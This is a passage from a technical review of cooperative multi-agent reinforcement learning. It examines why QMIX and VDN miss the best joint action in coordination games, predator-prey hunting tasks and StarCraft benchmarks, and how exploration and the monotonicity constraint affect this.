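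Ye and colleagues prove a similar result for policy-gradient methods, which adjust each agent's action probabilities directly and need no monotonicity constraint. Their example uses the payoff table (10, −30, −30; −30, 5, −30; −30, −30, 1). Suppose both agents choose the middle action, for a payoff of 5, and each then moves one per cent of its probability to the first action. They get 10 on average once in 10,000 plays, but they choose different actions and get −30 in about 2 per cent of plays. The average payoff falls from 5 to 4.3, so gradient steps lead both agents back to the middle action.

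*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point* argues that this analysis misses the sudden change in the loss when the greedy joint action changes. The objection is fair when the training data change with the team's policy, since Ye and colleagues keep the data fixed. The stable-point theory accounts for that change, but it assumes that the learner always finds the best fit, which is a gap when the theory is applied to QMIX. These different assumptions are why the stable-point theory can conclude that the worst joint action never holds a team, while Ye and colleagues can conclude that any joint action can.

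### Two theorems on exploration

Mahajan and colleagues study how QMIX's failures depend on exploration, using a game with n agents who each have k actions, numbered from 0 to k − 1. The team gets R + δ if every agent chooses action 0, nothing if the action numbers add up to between 1 and k − 2, and R otherwise. Action k − 1 is always safe because it guarantees the team R, and δ is the extra reward for coordinating on action 0.

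Their theorem on uniform exploration assumes that every joint action has equal weight and that QMIX finds the best monotonic fit. It concludes that QMIX misses the extra reward whenever

δ ≤ R ( √( a(b + 1)/(a + b) ) − 1 )

where b is the number of joint actions worth nothing and a the number worth R. For two agents with three actions this is the cautious bound of R/2 given earlier. The proof also needs a third premise, that only two symmetric forms of the fit can be the best one, and this fails in larger games. With ten actions the bound is 4R. But at δ = 4R, a monotonic table that ranks action 0 first has an error of 12.2R², while any table that ranks another action above it for either agent has an error of at least 12.5R². Ideal QMIX would find the prize there, contrary to the theorem.

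For epsilon-greedy exploration, Mahajan and colleagues let ε fall over training to a final value v. They then give QMIX the most favourable data they can. The best joint action gets a share of 1 − v, and all the others divide v equally. With these weights, the same comparison of two fits gives the bound

δ ≤ R ( √( (a/(a + b)) · (1 + vb/((1 − v)(a + b))) ) − 1 )

The formula in their proof mistakenly uses *a* instead of *a*/(*a* + *b*). With two agents and three actions each, all nine joint actions are equally common when v = 8/9, so the bound should be R/2 again. The formula above gives R/2, but theirs gives 3.2R. Their formula also implies that QMIX misses an extra reward of 1.4R when v is almost zero and the data contain almost only the best joint action.

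The final theorem replaces v with v/2 to allow for chance variation in how often each joint action occurs. With the missing factor restored, the bound on δ is then negative for any number of agents and actions and any v up to 1, so the theorem applies to no games.

Mahajan and colleagues conclude from this theorem that more exploration within a fixed training time lowers QMIX's chance of learning the best action, a result they call surprising. Even a correct theorem of this form would not establish that, because it gives only a lower bound on the probability of failure, and the bound can rise while the probability itself stays the same or falls.

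### When more exploration helps

Exact fits for two agents with three actions each show that the claim still holds for some teams. The payoff table is (R + δ, 0, R; 0, R, R; R, R, R), and the agents explore separately. The table below gives the threshold that the extra reward δ must exceed for ideal QMIX to end with both agents choosing A.

| Exploration | Team that already chooses A | Team that already chooses C |
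|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 0.19R | 1.13R |
| ε = 1 | 0.84R | 0.84R |

Suppose R = 10 and the prize is 15, so that δ is half of R. A team that has found the prize keeps it at ε = 0.1 but loses it at ε = 1. The extra exploration adds many plays in which one agent chooses A and earns nothing, and the fit accommodates these plays by underestimating the prize. Mahajan and colleagues describe this effect.

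If the prize is 20, a team that favours C does not find it at ε = 0.1, because the agents hardly ever both choose A, but it does find it at ε = 1. Zhang and colleagues' explanation that exploration is too low is therefore correct with this prize.

Low exploration preserves whatever the team is doing, good or bad. At ε = 1 all joint actions get equal weight regardless of the starting point, and ideal QMIX converges to the equal-weight fit. High exploration therefore helps only when that fit ranks the best joint action first, as it does in the 8/−12/0 game but not in the variant (8, −12, −12; −12, 3, 0; −12, 0, 5). In the variant, a team that has learned to choose A keeps earning 8 until ε rises to about 0.94, after which the best fit has both agents choosing C for a payoff of 5.

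Exploration can hurt VDN even in the 8/−12/0 game. When both agents favour B, each plays A with probability ε/3, which never reaches the 0.375 needed for them to switch to A, so uniform random exploration cannot move the team to the best joint action. When both favour A, the probability falls below 0.375 once ε exceeds 0.94, so too much exploration can move the team off the best joint action.

Most training runs start near ε = 1 and end near 0.05, so a team goes through both high and low exploration. For ideal QMIX, the equal-weight fit determines the joint action early in training, and low exploration then preserves it. With R = 10 and a prize of 15, the team would settle on C during random play and stay there. In the 8/−12/0 game, the same schedule should lead it to A and keep it there. A real network on that schedule also has to overcome the early updates that lower A's value, before its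 error falls below 344.

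## What trained networks did in small coordination games

A QMIX network trained on random play of the 8/−12/0 game could settle on either of two tables. In the closest monotonic table, which has a total squared error of 288, both agents choose A. In the other, which has an error of 320, they avoid A. The first updates tend to push a network towards this second table. Son and colleagues tested this case when they introduced the game in 2019.

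### The 8/−12/0 game at full exploration

Both agents chose actions at random (ε = 1) for all 20,000 plays, and the replay buffer held them all. Each update sampled 32 plays. The table compares the values the two methods learned with the best fits for equal weights.

| Joint actions | Payoff | QMIX, trained | Monotonic fit, A last | Monotonic fit, A first | VDN, trained | Best sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
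| Both choose A | 8 | −8.08 | −8 | 8 | −5.42 | −6.2 |
| Exactly one chooses A | −12 | −8.08 | −8 | −6 | −4.70 to −3.87 | −4.9 |
| Neither chooses A | 0 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0 | −6 | −3.63 to −3.02 | −3.6 |
| Total squared error | | 320 | 320 | 288 | 458 | 455 |

The QMIX network learned values that almost exactly matched the second-best table. Its agents chose B and C, which gave a payoff of 0, and it underestimated the value of the best joint action by 16.

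Chance variation in the data can't explain this. Over 20,000 random plays, the share in which an agent chooses A stays within about 0.01 of one third, and the fit that ranks A first is better as long as that share is above 0.316. Network size can't explain it either, because a single hidden unit can produce the better table with either ReLU or ELU. Son and colleagues used ReLU, which turns negative inputs into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

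Son and colleagues interpret the experiment as a comparison of expressive power, because full exploration visits every joint action. That is right for VDN, whose best-fitting sum ranks A last, but not for QMIX, which could have represented a better table than the one it learned. QMIX's result is consistent with a network that pushes A down in early updates and then cannot get past the error of 344. The evidence is thin, with only one trained table per method, but the network that Zhang and colleagues trained learned nearly the same table.

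### Random tables and a narrow peak

In the same paper, Son and colleagues also trained each method as before on 310 random payoff tables for two agents with three actions each, with every payoff between 0 and 1. QTRAN found the best joint action on every table. VDN and QMIX both matched it on 114 tables and fell short by the same amount on 177. Of the other 19, QMIX did better on 14 and VDN on 5. QMIX therefore found the best joint action on between 114 and 128 tables, or 37 to 41 per cent.

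Only about one of the 310 tables can have been monotonic, so QMIX often found the best joint action in tables it cannot represent. But it did hardly better than plain averaging. When each agent ranks its actions by their average payoff in such a table, it puts its part of the best joint action first about 64 per cent of the time, and both agents do so about 40 per cent of the time. QMIX also matched VDN on 94 per cent of the tables. Training therefore seems to have left most of the mixing network's extra freedom unused on small random tables.

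Another game had 21 actions per agent and two peaks. The higher peak has a payoff of 10 but is narrow. The payoff falls by 1 if one agent is one step off and by 9 if it is three steps off. The lower peak has a payoff of 5 and is three times as wide, so one agent being three steps off lowers the payoff by only 1. VDN and QMIX both ended on the lower peak. Choosing actions by their average payoff against a random partner would also lead there, since an agent's action at the wide peak averages −1.9 and its action at the narrow peak −3.1. As in the two-hill game of Panait and colleagues, the team loses half the available reward because small mistakes reduce the payoff less at the lower peak.

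### Six agents

Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019), in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, moved from two agents to six. They compared VDN, but not QMIX, with independent learners, a single network with one output per joint action, and sums over groups of agents. In a sum over pairs, for example, each of the 15 pairs has a score for every combination of its two members' actions, and the joint value is the sum of the pairs' scores. Such a sum can represent much more than VDN, but agents can no longer find its maximum by each choosing alone.

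Every network trained on 100,000 joint actions drawn uniformly at random, and each experiment ran ten times. The last four columns show how much reward the team lost, on average, by playing the joint action the network ranked highest.

| Game | Reward | Best | VDN | All pairs | All triples | One output per joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 6 minus the size of the larger group when agents split between two actions | 3 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
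| Platonia dilemma | 6 if exactly one agent sends a telegram, otherwise 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Climb | 6 if all choose A, 0 if only some do, 3 if nobody does | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Penalty | 6 if all choose A or all choose C, 3 if all choose B, 0 if only some choose B, −6 otherwise | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Aloha | 2 for each island whose broadcast gets through, −1 for each one that a neighbour jams | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

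Independent learners lost as much as VDN on the last four games and slightly less on dispersion, which is expected because both methods rank actions by the same averages. VDN did much better on a sixth game, where it identified 700 of the 779 best joint actions. In that game, firefighters choose between two neighbouring houses, and a second firefighter at the same fire adds less than the first.

The climb game is a six-agent game similar to the 8/−12/0 game. Relative to the safe payoff of 3, the prize for coordinating on A is 3 and the penalty for a failed attempt is also 3. Against five random partners, A averages 0.02 and each of the other actions averages 0.40, because all five partners choose A in only 1 of 243 plays on average. The monotonicity constraint alone would also lead agents to avoid A. According to the threshold formula for several agents, the exact monotonic fit ranks A first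 only if the prize is more than about 6.6 times the penalty, and here they are equal. A perfectly trained QMIX would therefore also have chosen the safe payoff of 3 under random play.

The sum over pairs solved the climb game, but the sum over triples did not, even though its average squared error was smaller (0.17 against 0.25). The sum over triples fitted the 728 ordinary joint actions more closely but gave the best joint action a negative value. QMIX also fits the other joint actions at the expense of the best one in the 8/−12/0 game. The climb game result shows that a more expressive method can fit the payoffs better and choose a worse action. In the penalty game, the sum over pairs lost more than VDN did.

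A network with one output per joint action has no constraint, yet it lost an average of 2.7 on the climb game, as it would if nine runs in ten missed the best joint action. It was trained on each of the 729 joint actions only about 137 times, and its learning rate was low. Too little training can therefore keep a network from finding the best joint action, as can averaging or the constraint.

In a longer study two years later, *Analysing factorizations of action-value networks for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2021) tested larger groups and then larger teams. With a team of six, only groups of five learned the right values on the Platonia dilemma, and no group size up to five was enough on the penalty game. On the dispersion game, VDN ranked 5 of the 20 best joint actions at the top with six agents, 124 of 252 with nine, and 186 of 924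 with twelve. Picking the same number of joint actions at random would give about 6, 124 and 208. VDN learned nothing useful about this game because both actions have the same average payoff when everyone else acts at random.

### A larger penalty

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) tests neural networks on the two games of Claus and Boutilier, raising the penalty step by step. The results for five methods without a monotonicity constraint show how general the problem is. One is independent Q-learning, and the other four adjust action probabilities directly. Of those four, IA2C and IPPO train each agent separately, while MADDPG and COMA also use a shared estimate of value during training. The returns are totals over 25 plays, so 250 means the team got the full 10 every time.

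| Game | Best possible | Independent Q-learning | IA2C and IPPO | MADDPG | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 275 | 195 | 175 | 170 | 185 |
| Penalty 0 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Penalty 25, 50, 75 or 100 | 250 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With no penalty, every method earned the maximum. With a penalty of 25, every method played the safe action and earned 2 per play, and a penalty of 100 gave the same result. Calculations based on averages predict that the switch to the safe action happens at a penalty of 8. The results are consistent with that threshold but don't locate it, because 8 falls between the tested penalties of 0 and 25.

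The experiment can't separate the effect of averaging from that of the monotonicity constraint, because both favour the safe action at a penalty of 25. Under equal weights, a monotonic table that ranks B first has a squared error of 817, while the best one that ranks A first for both agents has an error of 1,033. Separating the two causes would require payoffs for which they lead to different actions, as in the 8/−12/0 game.

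The climbing game gave more mixed results. Independent Q-learning averaged 195 with a standard deviation of 68, which five runs would produce if two found the joint action worth 11, one stopped at 7 and two at 5. Luck early in training evidently affects the outcome. Results did not vary this way in the penalty game, where all five deep methods failed at a penalty of 100. The carefully tuned table-based learners of Matignon and colleagues nearly always succeeded at that penalty.

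### More agents, then more actions

The most recent of these tests changes the size of the team and the number of actions separately. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses random "risk-reward" tables, built as follows:

1. For each agent and each action, draw a reward at random between 0 and 10/n, where n is the number of agents.
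2. If all agents choose matching actions, pay the team the sum of their rewards.
3. Otherwise, charge the team the sum of their rewards.
4. Shuffle the names of each agent's actions, so that matching actions do not share a name.

The agents started at ε = 1 and lowered it to 0.05 over 50,000 steps, and each setting used five random tables. The paper's score for a positive payoff runs from 0, for the smallest positive payoff in the table, to 1, for the largest. With three agents and five actions, QMIX scored close to 0 because the team had agreed on matching actions, but on nearly the least rewarding set. In a typical table of this size, that set is worth about 3 and the best set about 7.

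The average payoffs suggest why. A team that fails to match loses the sum of its rewards, so an action with a larger reward also loses more when the others don't match it. Two partners choosing at random among five actions both match an agent's action once in 25 plays on average. An extra point of reward on the agent's own action therefore lowers that action's average payoff by 0.92. An extra point on a partner's matching action lowers the same average by 0.12 and lowers the averages of the agent's other actions by 0.20, so the action gains only 0.08 relative to them. As a result, each agent begins by preferring the actions that could earn the team least. Once the team settles on any matching set of actions, an agent that switches alone turns the team's gain into a loss, so the team can't reach a better set by improving one agent's action at a time.

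With five agents and five actions, QMIX and the other existing methods in the test rarely got a positive payoff. With five agents and eight actions, the rewarded joint actions were too sparse for any of them to find reliably. A third difficulty here is that the best joint action may be missing from the replay buffer, in which case no way of weighting or fitting the data can help. The buffer holds 5,000 plays. Under fully random play, the best joint action would appear in it about 40 times in the first setting and between once and twice with five agents and five actions. With five agents and eight actions, it would appear in only about one buffer out of seven.

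These tables have a penalty for disagreement in nearly every cell, which is probably harsher than most tasks. Still, the failure in them worsens quickly as the team grows when the penalties stay about the same size.

### Random play and near-greedy play

Some of these studies seem to disagree about what makes QMIX and VDN fail, and much of the disagreement comes from how the agents behaved while gathering data. Both Son and colleagues and Castellini and colleagues used random play for their payoff tables. In the risk-reward games and the benchmark, the agents acted more and more on what they had learned.

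Son and colleagues trained VDN and QMIX on a game called "Gaussian Squeeze" under two exploration schedules. Ten agents each choose how much of a resource to use, on a scale from 0 to 9, and the team's reward peaks when the scaled total is about 8. More usage by one agent helps when the others use little and hurts when they use a lot, so the payoffs are non-monotonic. Both methods reached the best total when ε was lowered from 1 to 0.1 during training, and both did much worse when ε stayed at 1. This is probably because random choices give a scaled total of about 4.5 on average, where using more is nearly always better, so all ten agents learn to use more and together overshoot the peak. When the agents act almost greedily, the data come from totals close to the team's current one, so small corrections are probably enough to reach the peak.

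When a lower, wider peak was added at a total of 5, near-greedy play no longer had an advantage. VDN and QMIX learned a poor policy even though ε fell during training.

The two versions differ in whether agents can reach the best joint action by switching one at a time. Three of the games that VDN failed under random play in the six-agent experiments allow this, at least in part. In the dispersion game, every switch from the larger group to the smaller one raises the reward until the split is even. In the Platonia dilemma, VDN had all six agents stay silent, because against random partners silence averages 0.94 and sending a telegram averages 0.19. But when everyone is silent, a single agent can raise the reward from 0 to 6 by sending a telegram, and a team acting mostly on its current preferences would soon come across that. In Aloha, a team that starts from silence can reach a reward of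 at least 4 out of a possible 6 by adding one broadcast at a time. These failures are probably due more to random play than to VDN.

The climb and penalty games are different because no agent can raise the reward by switching alone from the safe joint action, and switching alone to A lowers it. Near-greedy play therefore keeps the team where it is, as it does in the 8/−12/0 game. This also limits what one can conclude from *Beyond Monotonicity*, which reports that an unconstrained version of QMIX missed the best joint action under random play and found it under epsilon-greedy play. Without the constraint, a mixing network can fit the payoffs and still assign high utilities to the wrong actions. Near-greedy play helps correct this separate fault.

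The table collects the comparisons that change one condition and leave the game otherwise alone or nearly so.

| Condition | Comparison | Effect on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty against prize | Penalty game, penalty raised from 0 to 25 and then to 100, prize 10 | All five unconstrained methods go from 10 per play to 2, with no further change after 25 |
| Number of agents | Risk-reward games, from three agents to five, with five actions each | QMIX goes from a small positive payoff to rarely any |
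| Number of actions | Risk-reward games, from five actions to eight, with five agents | Rewarded joint actions become too rare to find |
| Exploration | Gaussian Squeeze with one peak, ε falling to 0.1 or fixed at 1 | VDN and QMIX succeed with falling ε and do much worse with fixed ε |
| Starting point | Separate VDN runs by Wan and colleagues on one table, ε = 0.4 | About 35 per cent end at the best joint action and 65 per cent at a worse one |

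The results in the first three rows are in the direction expected from both averaging and the constraint. The fourth would reverse in some other games, because more random play helps a team stuck at a safe action when the equal-weight fit favours the prize. None of these studies varied QMIX's own starting point on a fixed payoff table, which would be the most direct test of whether early training decides the outcome.

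### What a single step leaves out

Experiments on one-step games, whose payoffs are fixed, cannot show what a team does when its own success changes the payoffs, as can happen in longer tasks. Suppose two robots can try to lift the crate of the 8/−12/0 game repeatedly until they succeed, with a discount factor of 0.99. Early in training, when the estimated value of the future is 0, the payoffs match those of the one-step game. Once the robots can lift the crate reliably, waiting one step is worth 0.99 × 8 = 7.92, only 0.08 less than lifting now, while a lone attempt still carries a penalty of 12. With equal weights, even the exact monotonic fit would then rank waiting first.

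Time can also make coordination easier. A robot that sees its partner take hold of the crate can lift a moment later, so the two no longer have to guess at the same instant. Castellini and colleagues argue that any limitation found in one-step games must be even greater in the corresponding longer tasks. That is true if the longer task repeats the same simultaneous choice with the same penalties, but it may not be if agents can watch each other or if the team can recover from one agent's mistake a step later.

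## Whether the failure appears in longer tasks

In a task with several steps, QMIX uses its highest fitted value for one state in the learning targets for earlier states. In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid and colleagues prove that if the best monotonic fit has a single highest entry, that entry equals the true value of its joint action. So if the agents choose badly in one state, the targets for earlier states use the value of that bad choice.

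In a state with the payoff table (8, −12, −12; −12, 3, 0; −12, 0, 5), ideal QMIX has both agents choose C after random play, for a reward of 5. Suppose that one step earlier agent 1 can either enter this state or take a certain 6. With a discount factor of 0.99, entering is worth 7.92 to a team that then gets the 8, but QMIX's target for entering is 4.95, so agent 1 takes the 6. The loss shrinks slowly with distance, and fifty steps earlier the missing 3 points still lower the target by 1.8. A team that stops entering the state also collects little data from it, which makes the 8 even harder to find.

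Researchers have looked for this failure mainly on two benchmarks, a hunting task that punishes failed coordination and a set of StarCraft battles.

### Hunting in pairs

In *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019), Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson designed a family of predator-prey tasks around relative overgeneralisation. They illustrate the problem with two hunters who have cornered a dangerous animal. Attacking alone can lead to serious injury, and each hunter at first sees the other behave randomly, so each may learn never to attack.

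In the task, eight predators hunt eight prey on a grid. A predator can move in four directions, stay where it is, or try to capture a prey within reach. If at least two predators try to capture the same prey in the same step, the team gets a reward of 10, and the prey and its captors leave the grid. If only one tries, the team gets a penalty. Every capture removes at least two predators, so the team can make at most four captures, for a total reward of 40.

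Two predators next to the same prey have six actions each. The reward is 10 if both try to capture it, negative (by the size of the punishment) if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. This is the 8/−12/0 game with more actions and a smaller punishment relative to the reward for a joint capture. Without a punishment, the payoff table is monotonic, because trying to capture never lowers the reward.

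With a punishment of 2, QMIX never learned a policy with a positive return in the experiments of Rashid and colleagues. MADDPG and MASAC, which train separate policy networks with an unconstrained joint value, also failed. So did QPLEX, a value-decomposition method that can represent any joint value satisfying IGM. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that a central learner that received all the agents' observations also failed to capture prey properly on a similar task with a punishment. It describes a typical failed team as crowding into a corner of the grid. The monotonicity constraint can't explain the failures of learners that don't have it.

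Rashid and colleagues also tested whether the error came from the learning targets or from the monotonic fit. They trained QMIX on targets from a second network that had no monotonicity constraint, and it still failed. The second network evaluated only the next joint action that QMIX ranked highest, so if that action was not to attack, the target contained an accurate value for not attacking. Reweighting the errors in the fit without the second network also failed. Weighted QMIX, which combines the two changes, solved the task.

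### Punishments of 0, 2 and 5

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* varied the punishment. Every method did well without one, but as it grew, agents trained with the existing methods stopped attempting captures and their returns fell to about 0. Weighted QMIX performed adequately at moderate punishments but not at larger ones. The paper's own method, which repeats the monotonic fit over several rounds, did best even at a punishment of 5. The paper also tested QMIX with more exploration, either lowering ε over a million steps instead of 50,000 or keeping it at 1 throughout.

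The table shows these results alongside two calculations for a pair of predators next to the same prey. The calculations use the formulas from the one-step games.

| Punishment | Average reward against a random partner: capture; any other action | First choice of the exact monotonic fit under random play | QMIX, ε lowered over 50,000 steps | QMIX, more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67; 0 | Capture | Captures prey | Not reported |
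| 2 | 0; −0.33 | Capture | Return about 0 | Captures prey |
| 5 | −2.5; −0.83 | Capture | Return about 0 | Fails |

With more exploration, QMIX succeeded when capturing had the higher average payoff and failed when it had the lower one. The exact monotonic fit ranks capturing first in both cases. At a punishment of 5, the fit has a squared error of 178.6 if it ranks capturing first and 204.5 if it ranks capturing last. Trained QMIX networks seem to follow the averages here rather than the exact fit, as they did on the 8/−12/0 game and on small random tables. The comparison is rough because the real task has moving prey, partial observation and sometimes more than two predators near one prey.

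The averages also suggest why the usual schedule fails at a punishment of 2. Capturing has the better average only if the partner tries it with a probability above 1/7, and a random partner tries it with probability 1/6. Once predators favour another action, they try to capture with probability ε/6, which falls below 1/7 when ε drops under 0.857. This happens after about 7,500 steps on the 50,000-step schedule and about 150,000 on the million-step schedule. In that time, the predators must meet at a prey often enough to learn that capturing together is rewarded.

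Böhmer and colleagues concluded that methods such as QMIX, VDN and independent Q-learning cannot learn the best policy when the punishment for attacking alone outweighs the reward for the catch. At a punishment of 2, however, QMIX succeeded with more exploration. At a punishment of 5, these experiments don't show that the monotonicity constraint caused the failure, because a better monotonic table was available for the pair and QMIX did not find it.

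Once predators can capture prey reliably, they lose little by waiting a step, as with repeated attempts to lift the crate. This should favour waiting. Yet the teams that kept ε at 1 learned to capture prey, perhaps because prey move and a missed chance may not come back at the next step.

### Are StarCraft payoffs monotonic?

QMIX does well on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point* attributes this to the low stakes of each step. When three Stalkers fight five Zealots, the largest possible return is 1,000, made up of 750 for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for winning. One agent's action in one step changes only the damage it does and rarely changes the battle sharply, so a small departure from the best joint action reduces the return only slightly.

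The paper adds an example in which two agents each attack one of three enemies or hold fire, with enemy A already weakened. The team gets a reward of 2 if both attack the same enemy, 1 if they attack different ones, −1 if only one attacks and −2 if neither does. Each agent that attacks A adds another 0.1.

These payoffs are non-monotonic, because an agent whose partner attacks B does better by attacking B (2) than A (1.1). But A has the highest average payoff, 0.875 against 0.775 for B and C, so agents that learn averages both attack A and get the best payoff. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a trained team. The example also depends on one enemy being weaker. Without the bonus of 0.1 for attacking A, all three targets would have the same average, and the averages would not lead the agents to the same target.

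Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) make a stronger claim in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that the team's reward can be divided into individual rewards by crediting each agent with the damage it does, splitting the reward for a kill among the agents nearby and giving everyone the reward for winning. They infer that the joint value is also a sum of individual values. The joint value is the sum of the agents' expected returns, but each return still depends on what the other agents do. Suppose two enemies are each one shot from death. Two agents kill one enemy if they shoot the same one, and both enemies if they shoot different ones. The payoffs (1, 2; 2, 1) are non-monotonic, although the reward for each kill is easy to divide.

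Hu and colleagues call a task "purely cooperative" if raising one agent's utility never works against another's, and they show that monotonic mixing can represent such tasks. By this definition, a version of the 8/−12/0 game with a prize of 12 is not purely cooperative, even though the agents share every reward. The result therefore comes close to assuming monotonicity, and whether SMAC meets the definition depends on its payoffs. The wasted shot suggests that SMAC is not exactly monotonic, but also that the violations do little harm, because the agent can fire at the other enemy a moment later.

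### The same tuning for every method

Earlier papers had reported that several methods that relax the constraint scored higher than QMIX on SMAC. Hu and colleagues suspected that implementation details explained much of the difference. They searched the same kinds of settings for every method, including the optimiser, batch size, replay buffer and length of exploration. They tuned on two maps, then ran each method on nine hard maps with one general set of settings, using five training runs per result. Map names list the units, so 5m_vs_6m is five marines against six.

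The table gives median win rates in per cent, except in the last row, which gives the return on a predator-prey task in which two predators must attack together. VDN has a stricter constraint than QMIX, and the two methods on the right have looser constraints than QMIX.

| Map | VDN | QMIX | QPLEX | Weighted QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 43 | 75 | 68 | 56 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 87 | 84 | 78 | 75 |
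| Average of the other seven | 97.7 | 98.6 | 97.3 | 96.7 |
| Predator-prey return | 39 | 40 | 39 | 39 |

QMIX had the best overall average, and Hu and colleagues concluded that performance worsens as the constraint loosens, but the evidence for that ordering is thin. The largest gaps are on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, which was one of the two tuning maps. Averaged over the other seven maps, the four methods are within two points of one another, and the gap on any one of them is at most five points. VDN, which has the strictest constraint, scored slightly higher than Weighted QMIX overall. The results show that these looser methods had no overall advantage over QMIX on SMAC once QMIX had the same tuning.

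The predator-prey score is hard to interpret because Hu and colleagues do not state the punishment for a lone capture attempt. QMIX can reach a return of 40 either with no punishment, in which case every method solves the task, or with a punishment of 2 if it explores for long enough.

Their cleaner test changes only the constraint. It uses RIIT, a method they built in which each agent has its own policy network and a monotonic mixing network estimates the joint value. The agents do not choose actions by maximising utilities, so the method works with or without the constraint. Removing the absolute value that keeps the mixing weights non-negative made RIIT clearly worse on the SMAC maps they tested and on a predator-prey task with continuous actions. Removing the constraint from VMIX, another method with separate policies, also slowed learning on SMAC.

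Hu and colleagues attribute the benefit to a smaller search space. The constraint rules out negative mixing weights, which halves the range of each weight, so learning wastes fewer samples on useless settings. This explanation is plausible if good solutions have non-negative weights, as they probably do on SMAC, where the mixing functions QMIX learns are close to weighted sums. The constraint would exclude the best solution on a task where that solution needs a negative weight.

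Later results on SMAC mostly agree. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point* counted the maps on which each method finished best or worst, treating differences within 0.05 as ties. QMIX was among the best on three maps and the worst on one, while QPLEX was among the best on one and the worst on three. The paper's multi-round method was among the best on six, but it did only slightly better than its single-round version. On SMACv2, a more random successor to SMAC with the same kind of reward, that method and QMIX had similar win rates.

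### More exploration on the StarCraft maps

If SMAC were exactly monotonic and the mixing network could fit its values, the mix of joint actions in the replay buffer would matter little, because a single set of values could fit them all. Rashid and colleagues tested this indirectly by lowering the exploration rate ε from 1 to 0.05 over a million steps instead of the usual 50,000. On 3s5z and 5m_vs_6m, two of the easier maps, both versions of Weighted QMIX clearly outperformed QMIX and the other baselines under the slower schedule. On bane_vs_bane, which has 24 agents, Weighted QMIX solved the task under both schedules and QMIX did not.

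They attribute QMIX's trouble to its attempt to fit the values of many poor joint actions. Having many agents makes this worse. Halfway through the slower schedule, ε is about 0.525, and all 24 agents choose their preferred actions at once in fewer than one step in ten million. At the final ε of 0.05, they do so in only 29 per cent of steps. Weighted QMIX learned from similarly exploratory data, so the task could be learned from such data. But it also used a second value network, and on 5m_vs_6m reweighting the errors without that network made QMIX significantly worse. The experiment therefore shows that QMIX is sensitive to exploration on these maps, but not that the constraint is the only reason.

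The harder maps gave mixed results:

- On 6h_vs_8z, more exploration was necessary, and only Weighted QMIX learned a good policy from it.
- On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, more exploration helped no method, and QMIX came close to solving the map anyway.
- On corridor, only QMIX with the slower schedule won any battles. Weighted QMIX did much better there after Rashid and colleagues changed the design of its second network.

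Hu and colleagues later got QMIX to work on 6h_vs_8z by tuning it. Lowering ε over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 raised its win rate by 38 per cent, but lowering it over a million steps made learning collapse. The two studies used different versions of StarCraft II, so their win rates are not directly comparable, but both suggest that lowering ε over a million steps was too slow for QMIX on this map.

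Slow exploration fixed QMIX's failure in the hunting task but hurt its performance in some battles. As in the one-step games, more random play helps only where it favours the best joint action. On 3s5z, the usual exploration schedule already leads to a good policy, and extra random play mostly adds poor joint actions that QMIX must also fit.

### Learning from a fixed data set

In *offline* learning, agents train only on recorded data. In *B3C*, Kim and Sycara (2026) compared three ways of combining the agents' values in this setting: a sum, a monotonic network and a network without the monotonicity constraint. They tested them on simulated robots whose joints are divided among several agents. The unconstrained network did better overall than the other two, although the sum sometimes matched or slightly beat it on easy data sets.

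This contrasts with earlier online results for the same underlying method, in which monotonic and unconstrained mixing each did better on some tasks. Kim and Sycara think the difference comes from the fixed data. The policies being trained choose joint actions that rarely or never appear in the data set, and Kim and Sycara argue that a monotonic network is too limited to estimate the values of those actions well.

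They did not test this explanation separately, and one reason to doubt it is that a more flexible network can also make larger errors on joint actions missing from its training data. Their method limits such errors by capping the value of the next state at the highest return in the data set and by keeping the policies close to the recorded behaviour. The unconstrained network may do well only with these safeguards. Dropping the constraint would interfere with separate action in QMIX, but it does not here because each agent has its own policy network, as in RIIT.

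Lee and colleagues' results were more favourable to monotonic mixing. In their offline experiments, an ordinary monotonic mixer became unstable, and its values grew exponentially even on data from expert teams. After they rescaled the values during training, the monotonic mixer was best or second best in 17 of 24 combinations of task and training method. They compared it with sums, separate learners and a single network for the whole team, but not with a mixer that lacked the constraint, so their results do not contradict Kim and Sycara's. The results suggest that instability could explain part of the monotonic mixer's weakness in other offline experiments. Lee and colleagues also caution that the usual benchmarks reward agents at almost every step and that the agents' choices depend only weakly on one another.

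### What a benchmark score can say about the constraint

A win rate measures only how often the team wins. Agents that waste shots on a dying enemy may still win every battle, so a 100 per cent win rate is compatible with non-monotonic payoffs and many inferior joint actions. It does show that any harm from the constraint is too small to lose the battle. On some maps, tuning matters far more than the constraint. On corridor, Hu and colleagues raised QMIX's win rate from 0 to 100 per cent through tuning, without changing the constraint.

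A low score on the hunting task is just as ambiguous, since averaging and the constraint both discourage attacking as the punishment grows. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a longer task built around a table such as (10, 8, 0; 7, 5, 5), where the averages lead to the best joint action but the exact monotonic fit does not. If VDN solved such a task and QMIX did not, the constraint would be the likely cause.

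## Remedies that keep the constraint

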